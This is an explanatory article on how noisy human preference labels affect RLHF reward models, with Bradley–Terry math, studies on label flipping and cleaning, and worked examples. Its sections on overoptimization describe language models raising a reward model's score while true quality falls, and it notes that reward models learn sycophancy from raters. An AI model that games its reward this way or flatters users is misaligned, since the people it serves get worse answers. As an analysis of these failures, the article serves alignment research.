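# Does Realistic Rater Noise Help or Hurt Reward Models Trained on Preferences?

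## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and what counts as rater noise

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score. Companies that build chatbots train reward models on human judgments, usually comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns to predict these picks. The company then trains its language model to give answers that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

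The people who compare the answers (raters) often disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments when they see the same pair again. Researchers dispute whether this inconsistency harms the reward model, mostly averages out over a large dataset, or helps by preventing overconfident predictions.

RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one part of a longer training sequence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the part that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. A newer form of reinforcement learning is used for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Rater noise matters for tasks that have no such check.

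### From one choice to a score

To collect a comparison, developers draw two answers to a user's request, such as one for an explanation of Schrödinger's cat, and a rater marks a choice. The answers ideally come from a recent version of the language model the developers mean to improve. The form may offer more than two options: Lambert shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers usually reduce the mark to a binary record of which answer the rater chose and which the rater rejected, which discards preference strength, meaning how much better one answer is than the other. Users of the data usually cannot recover it by counting votes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets either rely on a single annotator or merge several annotations into one label.

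The reward model is typically a language model with a small added layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. To connect such numbers with choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the two scores and Δ = r(A) − r(B) for the reward gap. Then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50 percent. A gap of 2.197 gives 90 percent, because e^(−2.197) is one ninth and 1 / (1 + 1/9) is 0.9. A gap of 4.595 gives 99 percent. Only the gap counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

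Training lowers the average of the loss −log σ(Δ) over the dataset, where Δ is now the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Suppose the current gap in favour of A is 2.197. If the record lists A as the winner, the loss is −log 0.9, or 0.105. If the rater clicked the wrong button and the record lists B, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.303, about twenty-two times as much. How far a record moves the gap depends on the steepness of the loss, which is one minus the probability the model gave the recorded choice. This is 0.1 for the ordinary record and 0.9 for the reversed one. Nine ordinary records therefore balance one reversed record, so if raters choose A 90 times out of 100, the average loss is lowest when the gap in favour of A is 2.197.

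If all 100 raters had chosen A, the loss would keep falling as Δ grew, so no finite gap would be best. In practice, only the network's capacity, its other training examples and the length of training limit Δ. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train for one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. With one label per pair, opposing labels have to balance out across different pairs that the network treats as similar, which is a much looser kind of averaging than 100 votes on one pair.

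### What optimization does with the score

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n, they leave the language model unchanged, sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model to maximize the average score, normally minus a penalty of λ times KL, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL measures how far the model's answer distribution has moved from that of its starting model. It is the average, over the new model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Best-of-n also moves the distribution, with a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

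Optimizing hard enough against a reward model may lead to overoptimization, where further optimization raises the model's score while true quality falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model gives one of three answers, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true qualities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common answers correctly but badly overrates the rare one. With these numbers, best-of-n gives the following averages.

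| n | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A little best-of-n selection helps because it filters out the mediocre second answer, but heavy selection nearly always picks the rare, overrated bad answer. Not every scoring error has this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a reward model whose scores are all off by the same constant, so best-of-n picks the same answer as it would under the true scores. Errors do harm when they favour answers that optimization can reach.

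*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements of overoptimization. Human labels cost too much for a study of that size, so a larger "gold" reward model stood in for true human preference. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and tracked the gold score while optimizing against the smaller models. For best-of-n, the gold score rose and then fell, following d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy and α and β are constants that vary with the size of the reward model and its dataset. The KL penalty acted like early stopping in their runs. The policy stopped moving away from its starting point sooner, but the gold score at any given distance did not measurably improve. Overoptimization appeared even though the labels had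 no rater noise, since the answer with the higher gold score won every comparison.

### Four things that go by the name of noise

Rater noise is any difference, random or systematic, between the recorded comparisons and the preference that the reward model should learn. The flip rate, η, is the probability that a recorded comparison is the reverse of the intended one, which can happen for very different reasons.

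The simplest kind of rater noise is a slip. A rater misclicks, misreads the instructions or loses concentration late in a shift, and would probably choose differently if shown the pair again. Xu and colleagues use the word "error" only for such slips and for interface faults, and expect better training and clearer guidelines to remove many of them.

In preference data, close calls can look just like slips. When two answers are about equally good, raters who must pick a winner have to break the tie, and *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, counts this forced tie-breaking as a notable source of noise. Such noise is instance-dependent, meaning that the chance of a reversal varies from pair to pair, from near one half when the answers are about equal to near zero when one is obviously better. The Bradley–Terry formula also gives a probability near 50 percent when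 Δ is small, so it is debatable whether a close call that goes the "wrong" way departs from the model at all.

Raters also differ in lasting ways. Some consistently prefer long answers, and others short ones. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements in two datasets with several annotators per pair and found that most came from taste or unclear prompts. Length played a part in 38 percent of the disagreements in one dataset and 44 percent in the other.

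Biases that most raters share are harder to detect because they produce agreement. If nearly everyone favours the longer answer, or the one that flatters the user, the labels look clean but are wrong in the same direction. Lambert lists length, formatting and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of truth) among the known cases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose another, a shift in what raters reward when they work for long periods under stressful conditions. They have not yet tested this hypothesis, but their statistical point holds regardless. Independent errors centred on a stable preference matter less as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction remains however many labels are aggregated, and the reward model learns it.

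### Noise presupposes a target

Suppose 70 of 100 raters choose answer A and 30 choose B. If the prompt asked for the boiling point of ethanol and only A is correct, the 30 labels for B are wrong, the flip rate is 0.3, and the reward gap between A and B should be very large. If the prompt asked for a birthday poem and the target is what the population prefers, none of the labels are wrong and the gap should be log(0.7/0.3), or 0.847. Changing the 30 labels to A in that case would discard data about the population's preferences.

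A developer might also care how much people like each answer. Suppose the seventy prefer A by one unit of satisfaction and the thirty prefer B by ten. B yields 300 units of satisfaction and A yields 70, yet A wins 70 percent of comparisons and gets the higher score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result, which *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) summarizes. When preferences depend on something the reward model cannot observe, such as who is rating, and developers draw the pairs uniformly, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average probability of winning (the Borda count) and not by expected utility. Every rater in this example reported their preference accurately, and hiring more raters like them would not change the ranking.

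How error is defined can even reverse an empirical finding. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 500 items in which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another. Two months later, the same annotators had reviewed the pooled labels and explanations, including their own. When Chew and colleagues counted every departure from the consensus as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error. When they counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, ambiguous items had odds of error about a third lower than the rest. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues derived ambiguity from the annotation patterns, but the two definitions still give opposite results. The task was also not preference rating, where personal standards would probably matter more.

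### Help or hurt, by what measure and against what

Researchers commonly use three measures to evaluate reward models. Ranking accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer that should win. Calibration is how well the model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a 90 percent chance of winning, they win about 90 percent of the time. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *RewardUQ* (2026) describes for reward models. To calculate it, one sorts the predictions into bins, finds the gap between the mean stated probability and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. A bin with a mean prediction of 0.9 and an observed frequency of 0.75 has a gap of 0.15. The third measure, quality after optimization, is how good the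 answers actually are after best-of-n or reinforcement learning has optimized them against the reward model.

Label noise can slightly reduce a reward model's accuracy while improving its calibration. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30 percent of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset whose rankings come from a language model. The reward models kept 93 to 95 percent of their peak accuracy, and their calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The experiment did not test optimization against the reward models, and accuracy is a poor guide to how that will turn out. In the three-answer example above, the reward model correctly ranks 92 percent of pairs of different answers drawn from the starting model, but heavy selection still ruins the result. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that even a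 perfectly accurate reward model can make reinforcement learning arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model is likely to produce. A much less accurate one can then do better.

Test labels usually come from the same raters as the training labels, which complicates evaluation. If the true preference on a group of pairs is 90 to 10 and raters reverse a fifth of their choices at random, the recorded frequency is 74 percent. A reward model that predicts 0.74 then has no calibration error against the recorded labels, but an error of 0.16 against the true preference.

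Whether noise helps or hurts also depends on the baseline. The obvious one is the same dataset with clean labels, but careful labels cost more, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between fewer careful labels and more cheap ones. Once data are the limiting factor, adding labels improves results slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, with or without random noise in the labels. By that rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases the gain by about 12 percent. If noise helps by limiting the model's confidence, the fair baseline is a clean dataset with artificial regularization, such as label smoothing, which trains on a softened target like 0.9 instead of 1. Noisy labels that beat unregularized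 training on clean labels may well do worse than this regularized baseline.

There are three views on how rater noise affects reward models. The first is that noise damages them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models memorize the wrong labels and that optimization then exploits the resulting errors. The second is that random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, so noise makes training somewhat less data-efficient but leaves the ranking of answers mostly intact. The third is that noise helps, because disagreement keeps reward gaps from growing without limit. On this view, if raters disagree more on close pairs than on lopsided ones, their disagreement also records preference strength that the binary labels would otherwise lose.

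## The view that noise damages reward models

Raters often disagree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63 percent of comparisons, and OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on about 73 percent. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites both figures as a reason to look for wrong labels. People who think noise damages reward models doubt that more data solves the problem. They argue that a large network eventually learns individual reversed labels as if they were real preferences.

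### How a network comes to memorize reversed labels

The argument starts from the slope of the standard loss, |σ(Δ) − 1|, which determines how strongly each recorded comparison affects the reward gap Δ in training. The effect is strongest when the model ranks the pair against the label, as with the misclick in the earlier example. Once a reward model has learned roughly what raters like, it disagrees with most reversed labels.

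In a set of 100 pairs where one answer is clearly better, raters might reverse ten labels. If the model gives the better answer a 99 percent chance in every pair, each of the 90 correct labels contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.01, for a total of 0.9. Each of the ten reversed labels contributes 0.99, for a total of 9.9, so a tenth of the data supplies 92 percent of the summed gradient magnitude.

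The effect depends on whether the network can distinguish the ten pairs from the other 90. If it cannot, training shrinks all 100 score gaps together until the model gives the better answer a 90 percent chance of being preferred. If it can, it keeps wide gaps for the 90 and uses details of wording specific to each of the ten to give that pair a gap in the wrong direction. The training loss falls toward zero, but new answers that share those details also get the wrong scores. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) attributes the problem to a loss that treats near ties the same as pairs with a clear winner, which can lead to overfitting when the data are noisy.

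Deep networks have ample capacity to fit noisy labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave random labels to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained standard image networks on them. A network with about 1.6 million parameters matched all the random training labels. It then got 9.8 percent of the test images right, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, another network matched 95 percent of the random labels. When the team randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fit every training label, and their errors on test images rose steadily with the share randomized. Common safeguards against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights, usually failed to keep the networks from fitting random labels.

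Reward models are far larger than these networks, so they can surely memorize noise too. It is less certain that they do so in practice, because the image networks began to fit random labels only after several passes through the data, and developers usually train reward models for one pass. A perfect fit is also not harmful in itself. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, the same networks fit the true labels almost perfectly and still do well on new images.

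Pan and colleagues put the argument into a theorem in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. Let ρ(x) be the probability that the label on example x is wrong. Then

expected training loss = average over x of [(1 − ρ(x)) × loss against the true label + ρ(x) × loss against wrong labels]

They conclude that lowering the training loss also lowers the second term, which forces the model to memorize errors. The equation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. If ρ is 0.3 everywhere, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives the true label a probability of 0.7, which still ranks the right answer first. The model learns to prefer the wrong answer only where ρ exceeds one half, or where the network can fit each recorded label separately.

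Pan and colleagues trained a small network for up to 600 passes, with early stopping, on labels for single answers rather than comparisons, so the network could have fit each label separately. After they flipped some of the training labels, uncorrected training had the highest error of 17 methods on all three datasets. The damage carried over to reinforcement learning. On one safety test, a language model trained against the uncorrected reward model scored 0.217, compared with 0.268 for one trained against their corrected version. On another, the scores were much closer, at 0.727 and 0.745.

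Ordinary reward models get worse if training goes on long enough. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of about 170,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. Their paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, is the published successor to *Secrets of RLHF Part II*. The model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose until about step 4,500 and then fell. Accuracy held steady over the same period for models trained after the team flipped or smoothed the most suspect labels, which links the decline to those labels.

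With 153,000 training comparisons in batches of 32, one pass takes about 4,800 steps, so the decline started at about the point where training began to reuse the same labels. A developer who stops after one pass would avoid most of it.

### What happens when researchers add noise

The most direct test is to corrupt labels on purpose. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, did this for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. For each prompt, they drew eight answers from a 770-million-parameter language model and grouped them into four pairs. A gold reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the correct labels, which they then corrupted in one of three ways:

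- Random noise reversed every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise drew each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, so close pairs flipped most often.
- Gaussian noise added a random error to each answer's score before the comparison, to imitate a rater that is itself an imperfect reward model.

They adjusted each kind of noise to produce flip rates from 5 to 50 percent. They then trained the language model on the noisy pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the logistic loss directly to the language model, without a separate reward model. In DPO, the gap is a constant times how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's.

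Below 30 percent noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still beat the starting model more than half the time at 45 percent noise, but training made the model worse at 50 percent, where the labels carry no information. The three kinds of noise were about equally harmful at the same rate.

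The bend in the curve is expected, because each 10-point increase in noise removes a larger share of the remaining signal. Correct labels outnumber reversed ones by 40 points at 30 percent noise, by 20 points at 40 percent and by none at 50 percent. Gao, Alon and Metzler quote an estimate of 19 to 37 percent noise for crowd workers, so typical human data falls on the gentle part of the curve or near the bend, where noise does moderate damage.

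Stronger regularization did not repair the damage from noise. A heavier KL penalty did not help and sometimes hurt, and more dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered win rates substantially. These results come from DPO on a small model, so they do not show how a separate reward model would have performed in reinforcement learning.

Noise also seems to require more data. When Aouad and colleagues added Bradley–Terry noise, which changed a third of their 300,000 labels, their scaling formula fitted the results slightly less closely than with clean labels. They suspect noisy labels need more comparisons before the scaling pattern shows clearly.

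### Flipping and smoothing suspect labels

Wang and colleagues looked for wrong labels already present in HH-RLHF, which experiments with added noise do not measure. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders, and used the average reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers to estimate preference strength. For about a quarter of the pairs, the gap was below zero, meaning that the models on average gave the rejected answer a higher reward. In one such pair, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer is a paragraph of sensible advice.

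That quarter is hard to reconcile with the memorization argument, because the ten models had trained on those labels and still ranked the pairs the other way. It also suggests that many of the labels are wrong. As a check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the held-out comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 96 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest estimated strength, 54 percent of those near zero and 16 percent of the 500 with the lowest.

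The team then sorted the training data by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on either of the two weakest tenths did worse than chance on held-out pairs. Those trained on the next two tenths scored about 50 percent, and the remaining tenths produced useful models. Flipping the labels in the weakest fifth made that data about as useful for training as ordinary data. Label smoothing on the weakest tenth alone, with targets of 0.95 or 0.8, made accuracy rise faster and stay stable.

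The below-chance result is weaker evidence that noise damages reward models than it seems. Wang and colleagues selected the weakest fifth because its labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data. A model trained only on those labels learns the opposite pattern, so it fails on held-out pairs that follow the usual one. Flipping the labels fixes this because they then match the usual pattern. The same thing would happen if the labels reflected a sincere minority preference rather than noise.

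The reinforcement learning results are better evidence. In the published version, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare language models trained against repaired and ordinary reward models, using 100 prompts per test. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the language model whose reward model was trained with flipped labels won 66 times and lost 10 times. On ordinary requests for help, it won 20 and lost 20. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of chatbot quality, rose from 5.82 to 6.22.

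The repaired reward models also made training steadier. Without a KL penalty, the language model trained against the ordinary reward model drifted from its starting point quickly and erratically late in training, while those trained against repaired ones drifted at an even pace. According to the training notes in *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, the reward models were trained on only one pass through the data, so wrong labels may do some harm even without the repetition that memorization seems to require.

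### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

HH-RLHF is an old dataset with unusually low agreement, so the benefit of cleaning it may not carry over to other datasets. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Some methods use a language model or a set of reward models to identify labels that look wrong, then remove or flip those labels. Others filter the data by rules of thumb, such as prompt complexity. In the main experiments, Yeh and Li trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a public reward model not used in the cleaning.

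The best method removed a pair if at least four of six public reward models scored the rejected answer above the chosen one. The table gives the average scores for this method, for a variant that flips the labels of those pairs instead, and for training on the original data.

| Dataset | Original data | Majority vote, remove | Majority vote, flip | Methods (of 13) that beat the original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
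| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 8 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5 |

Removing the labels that a majority of judges rejected improved the score on every dataset, which supports the view that noise does damage. Most other attempts at cleaning did not help, and overall cleaning beat the original data in 22 of 52 cases across the four datasets. Removing the labels that GPT-4o alone rejected helped on three datasets but lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.51 to 5.66.

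Cleaning helped least on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. When Yeh and Li graded the answers with a second reward model, none of the 13 cleaning methods improved on the original data. This fits the idea that cleaning helps where human raters have made many mistakes.

Results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests, are harder to reconcile with this view, because wrong labels alone can hardly explain them. Removing the pairs that all six reward models ranked opposite to their labels cut the score from 6.32 to 3.27, but the majority rule, which removes all of those pairs and more, raised it to 8.48.

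Even the best method was unreliable outside the main experiments. With a different training algorithm, CPO, it lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.92 to 4.31. The grading may also be biased, because public reward models did both the voting and the scoring, so answers that fit their shared biases would count as improvements. Yeh and Li partly addressed this by having GPT-4o compare the answers as well, and people agreed closely with its judgments on a sample of 50 from HH-RLHF.

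### Reward models trained on curated data

Another way to test the damage view is to start with better labels and see how well the standard loss performs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after curation. Human annotators first checked a small part under a strict protocol, using search engines to verify factual claims and running code to see whether it worked. Language models then labelled more pairs, using the human decisions as examples. Finally, reward models trained on the results sorted the rest.

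The team trained eight reward models on the curated data with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. One with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 across seven benchmarks, ahead of an earlier 70-billion-parameter model at 73.8. By contrast, among earlier 27-billion-parameter reward models built on Google's Gemma 2, every variant with a modified loss averaged below the original, though Liu and colleagues limit this finding to that family.

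This is strong evidence that better data makes better reward models, but wrong labels were only part of what changed. The curators also searched for pairs similar to those the current model got wrong, which filled gaps in its training. The new reward models started from newer language models too.

Curation may also leave shared biases in place. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on Skywork's earlier preference set, the seed for the larger one, still learned to exploit surface cues. Those cues predicted the chosen answers in that dataset, so checking for inconsistent labels would not have exposed them.

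Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learned a weight for each label, which avoided having to decide which labels were wrong. The labels were 155,577 votes from Arena, a site where users compare chatbot answers. A vote gained weight if it helped the reward model predict 6,796 trusted comparisons in mathematics, science and coding, which came from qualified raters or automatic checks. Loss on a separate set of trusted comparisons fell by 15 percent, to 0.578. This implies an original loss of about 0.68, barely better than the 0.693 from giving each answer in a pair a 50 percent chance of being preferred.

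Methods that kept only the most useful votes and deleted the rest did worse, with a loss of 0.619 at best, so some deleted votes evidently still had value. Arena votes cover all sorts of requests, and the weights favour requests that resemble the technical target set, so the 15 percent improvement does not measure label error.

### Whether the removed labels were errors

Critics of cleaning object that these methods detect labels that disagree with a model, and such labels aren't necessarily errors. A label can also disagree because the two responses are close in quality or because the rater has unusual tastes. In the birthday poem example, a majority vote might remove all 30 minority labels. The remaining 70 would be unanimous, so they would put no upper limit on the reward gap between the two poems. Yeh and Li themselves warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints.

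Cleaning can improve results even when most of the removed labels are correct. Gao, Alon and Metzler tested a filter that removed every pair on which the gold model's confidence fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter discarded more than half of the data and still raised win rates under stochastic and Gaussian noise. Under stochastic noise, each label is more likely to be right than wrong, so most of the discarded labels were probably correct. But they came from close pairs, where errors are common and correct labels add little information. The filter did not help against random noise, which affects close pairs no more often than pairs with a clear winner.

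Comparing removal with flipping is a rough test of whether the suspect labels are reversed. If they are, flipping should work better, because it corrects the labels instead of discarding the pairs. Yeh and Li's main experiments tested five methods in both versions, and removal scored higher in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li also read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data, and some of the flagged labels were correct. Removing such pairs may well improve a dataset, but the improvement is not evidence that raters made errors.

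Flipping labels by majority vote raised the score on HH-RLHF and lowered it on the other three datasets. Wang and colleagues also got good results by flipping the most suspect labels in HH-RLHF. The dataset probably contains many labels that really are reversed.

In Wang and colleagues' study, however, the uncleaned reward model reached a higher peak accuracy than the cleaned ones on the original human labels in the held-out set, though not on the labels that GPT-4 had checked. They attribute the higher peak to fitting noise, but random slips cannot explain it, because memorizing a misclick on one pair does not help predict a misclick on another. If the difference is not due to chance, the uncleaned model learned some regular pattern in the raters' choices that GPT-4 does not share. That pattern could be a bias, such as favoring confident answers, or a legitimate preference that cleaning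 removed. Asking the original raters to review the suspect labels, as Chew and colleagues did for their language task, would help separate slips from preferences, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Yeh and Li did so.

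## The view that random noise mostly averages out

Developers may not need to separate raters' accidental errors from their sincere preferences. If the errors are random, correct labels still outnumber reversed ones over many comparisons, and a reward model that follows the majority ranks the answers correctly.

### How constant-rate flips change a preference

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a slip reverses each comparison with probability η, whatever the two answers are. The record lists A as the winner if the rater meant A and did not slip, or meant B and did. The probability of a record in favour of A is therefore

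q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = (1 − 2η)p + η

Subtracting one half from each side gives q − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½). If η is below one half, the factor 1 − 2η is positive, so q stays on the same side of one half as p but moves closer to it. With unlimited labels for this pair, the reward model still gives the higher score to the answer people prefer.

At a flip rate of 25 percent, a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 = 0.70. The reward gap that fits the labels falls from log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197 to log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. Wide gaps shrink by a larger proportion than narrow ones.

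| True preference for A | True gap | Recorded preference | Fitted gap | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.405 | 0.550 | 0.201 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.099 | 0.625 | 0.511 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 2.197 | 0.700 | 0.847 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 4.595 | 0.745 | 1.072 | 23% |

The same arithmetic applies to test labels. A reward model that ranks 90 percent of test pairs correctly agrees with only 70 percent of the labels if a quarter of the labels have been flipped at random. But given enough test pairs, the model that agrees most often with the noisy labels is also the most accurate. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) builds on this idea. Its training target is order consistency, which means putting answers in the right order, and best-of-n requires nothing more. The paper proves that a model trained to match the order in noisy annotations also matches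 the true order with high probability, though the preference probabilities it implies may be inaccurate.

### Shrunken gaps no longer add up

In the Bradley–Terry model, score gaps are additive. If A beats B 75 percent of the time and B beats C 75 percent of the time, each gap is 1.099. The gap between A and C is then 2.197, so A beats C 90 percent of the time.

Random flips break this rule. At a flip rate of 25 percent, the gaps between A and B and between B and C each shrink to 0.511, for a total of 1.022, but the direct comparison of A with C gives 0.847. No single set of scores fits all three pairs exactly. If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores put A about 0.455 above B and B about 0.455 above C, which preserves their order.

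Random label flips may change the correct ranking if the dataset compares some answers only indirectly. Suppose a fourth answer, D, beats C 95 percent of the time. D's true score is 2.944 above C's and A's is 2.197 above C's, so people would prefer D to A in 68 percent of comparisons. If raters only compare A with B, B with C, and D with C, the flips shrink D's lead over C to 0.969, while A's lead over B and B's lead over C still add up to 1.022. The reward model then ranks A above D, and more labels for the same three pairs will not correct the error.

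With enough data, random flips cannot change how a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers if raters compare every pair equally often. The model then ranks answers by their average probability of winning, and flips pull all these averages toward one half by the same factor, which preserves their order. Most real datasets contain only one or a few pairs per prompt, so they are far from meeting this condition. It is unclear how often flips change a ranking in practice.

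### The price in labels

Flips also make preferences harder to detect. Suppose 55 percent of people prefer A. The share observed in n labels has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, so it takes 400 labels for A's lead of 0.05 over an even split to equal two standard errors. Reversing 25 percent of the labels shrinks the lead to 0.025 and raises the number needed to 1,600, and reversing 40 percent shrinks it to 0.01 and raises the number to 10,000.

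The lead shrinks by the factor 1 − 2η, while the randomness of each label stays about the same. The number of labels needed depends on the square of the lead, so near a tie flips multiply it by

1 / (1 − 2η)²

For near-evenly split pairs, random flips multiply the number of labels needed to measure a preference equally precisely by about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10 percent, 4 at 25 percent, 25 at 40 percent and 100 at 45 percent. The multiplier is larger for lopsided pairs. At a flip rate of 25 percent, a 90-to-10 preference needs about nine times as many labels as it would without flips, although a few labels are enough to show which answer is ahead.

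For close pairs, the formula implies that lowering the flip rate from 25 to 10 percent helps roughly as much as collecting 2.56 times as many labels. Careful raters are therefore the better buy if their labels cost less than 2.56 times as much. Under the same formula, extra noise does the most harm in data that are already noisy. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and a researcher reverses a random 30 percent of them all, the flip rate becomes 40 percent, and the multiplier rises from 4 to 25.

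A developer with plenty of data might hardly notice such a loss. Aouad and colleagues propose a scaling law under which cutting 100,000 comparisons to 25,000 lowers the achievable gain in true reward by only about 6 percent.

### How much accuracy reward models keep

Shen and colleagues tested this view on four public datasets. They flipped a random share of the training labels and trained reward models from four base language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the share of peak accuracy that each reward model kept when 30 percent of the labels were flipped.

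| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS (Arena votes) | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant" and attribute this to the shrinkage derived above. As they added noise, the models' probabilities drifted toward 0.5 but mostly stayed on the same side of it, and accuracy depends only on the side. The drift also lowered the calibration error, as described earlier. On RewardBench, a public set of test pairs, accuracy in the chat and safety categories held up until Shen and colleagues had reversed about 40 percent of the labels.

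"Invariant" is too strong for the lower figures. They are shares of peak accuracy, which make a weak model look better than it is because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model's peak accuracy is 70 percent, keeping 78.9 percent of it means an accuracy of 55 percent, so the model keeps only about a quarter of its original lead over guessing. Keeping 95.4 percent means an accuracy of 67 percent, or more than four fifths of the lead. "Invariant" fairly describes the results on UltraFeedback and LMSYS, but not those of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH-RLHF. The chat version of Llama 2 did much better there, perhaps because Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset.

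Shen and colleagues also measured how accuracy depends on dataset size, which provides a check on the formula for how much data flipped labels waste. By that formula, a dataset with 30 percent of its labels flipped should be about as useful as a clean one 16 percent of its size. In their measurements, 10 to 25 percent of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95 percent of full accuracy, while PKU-SafeRLHF required at least half of the data. If flips only wasted data, models trained on HH-RLHF with 30 percent of labels flipped should have kept roughly 95 percent of their accuracy, and those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF less. The PKU-SafeRLHF models did keep less, but the HH-RLHF models kept only 79 to 93 percent, so the flips seem to have done more than waste data.

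Adding labels also does not always help. On RewardBench, a larger dataset often brought no improvement and sometimes made results worse. The subject matter of the prompts and answers mattered more than their number.

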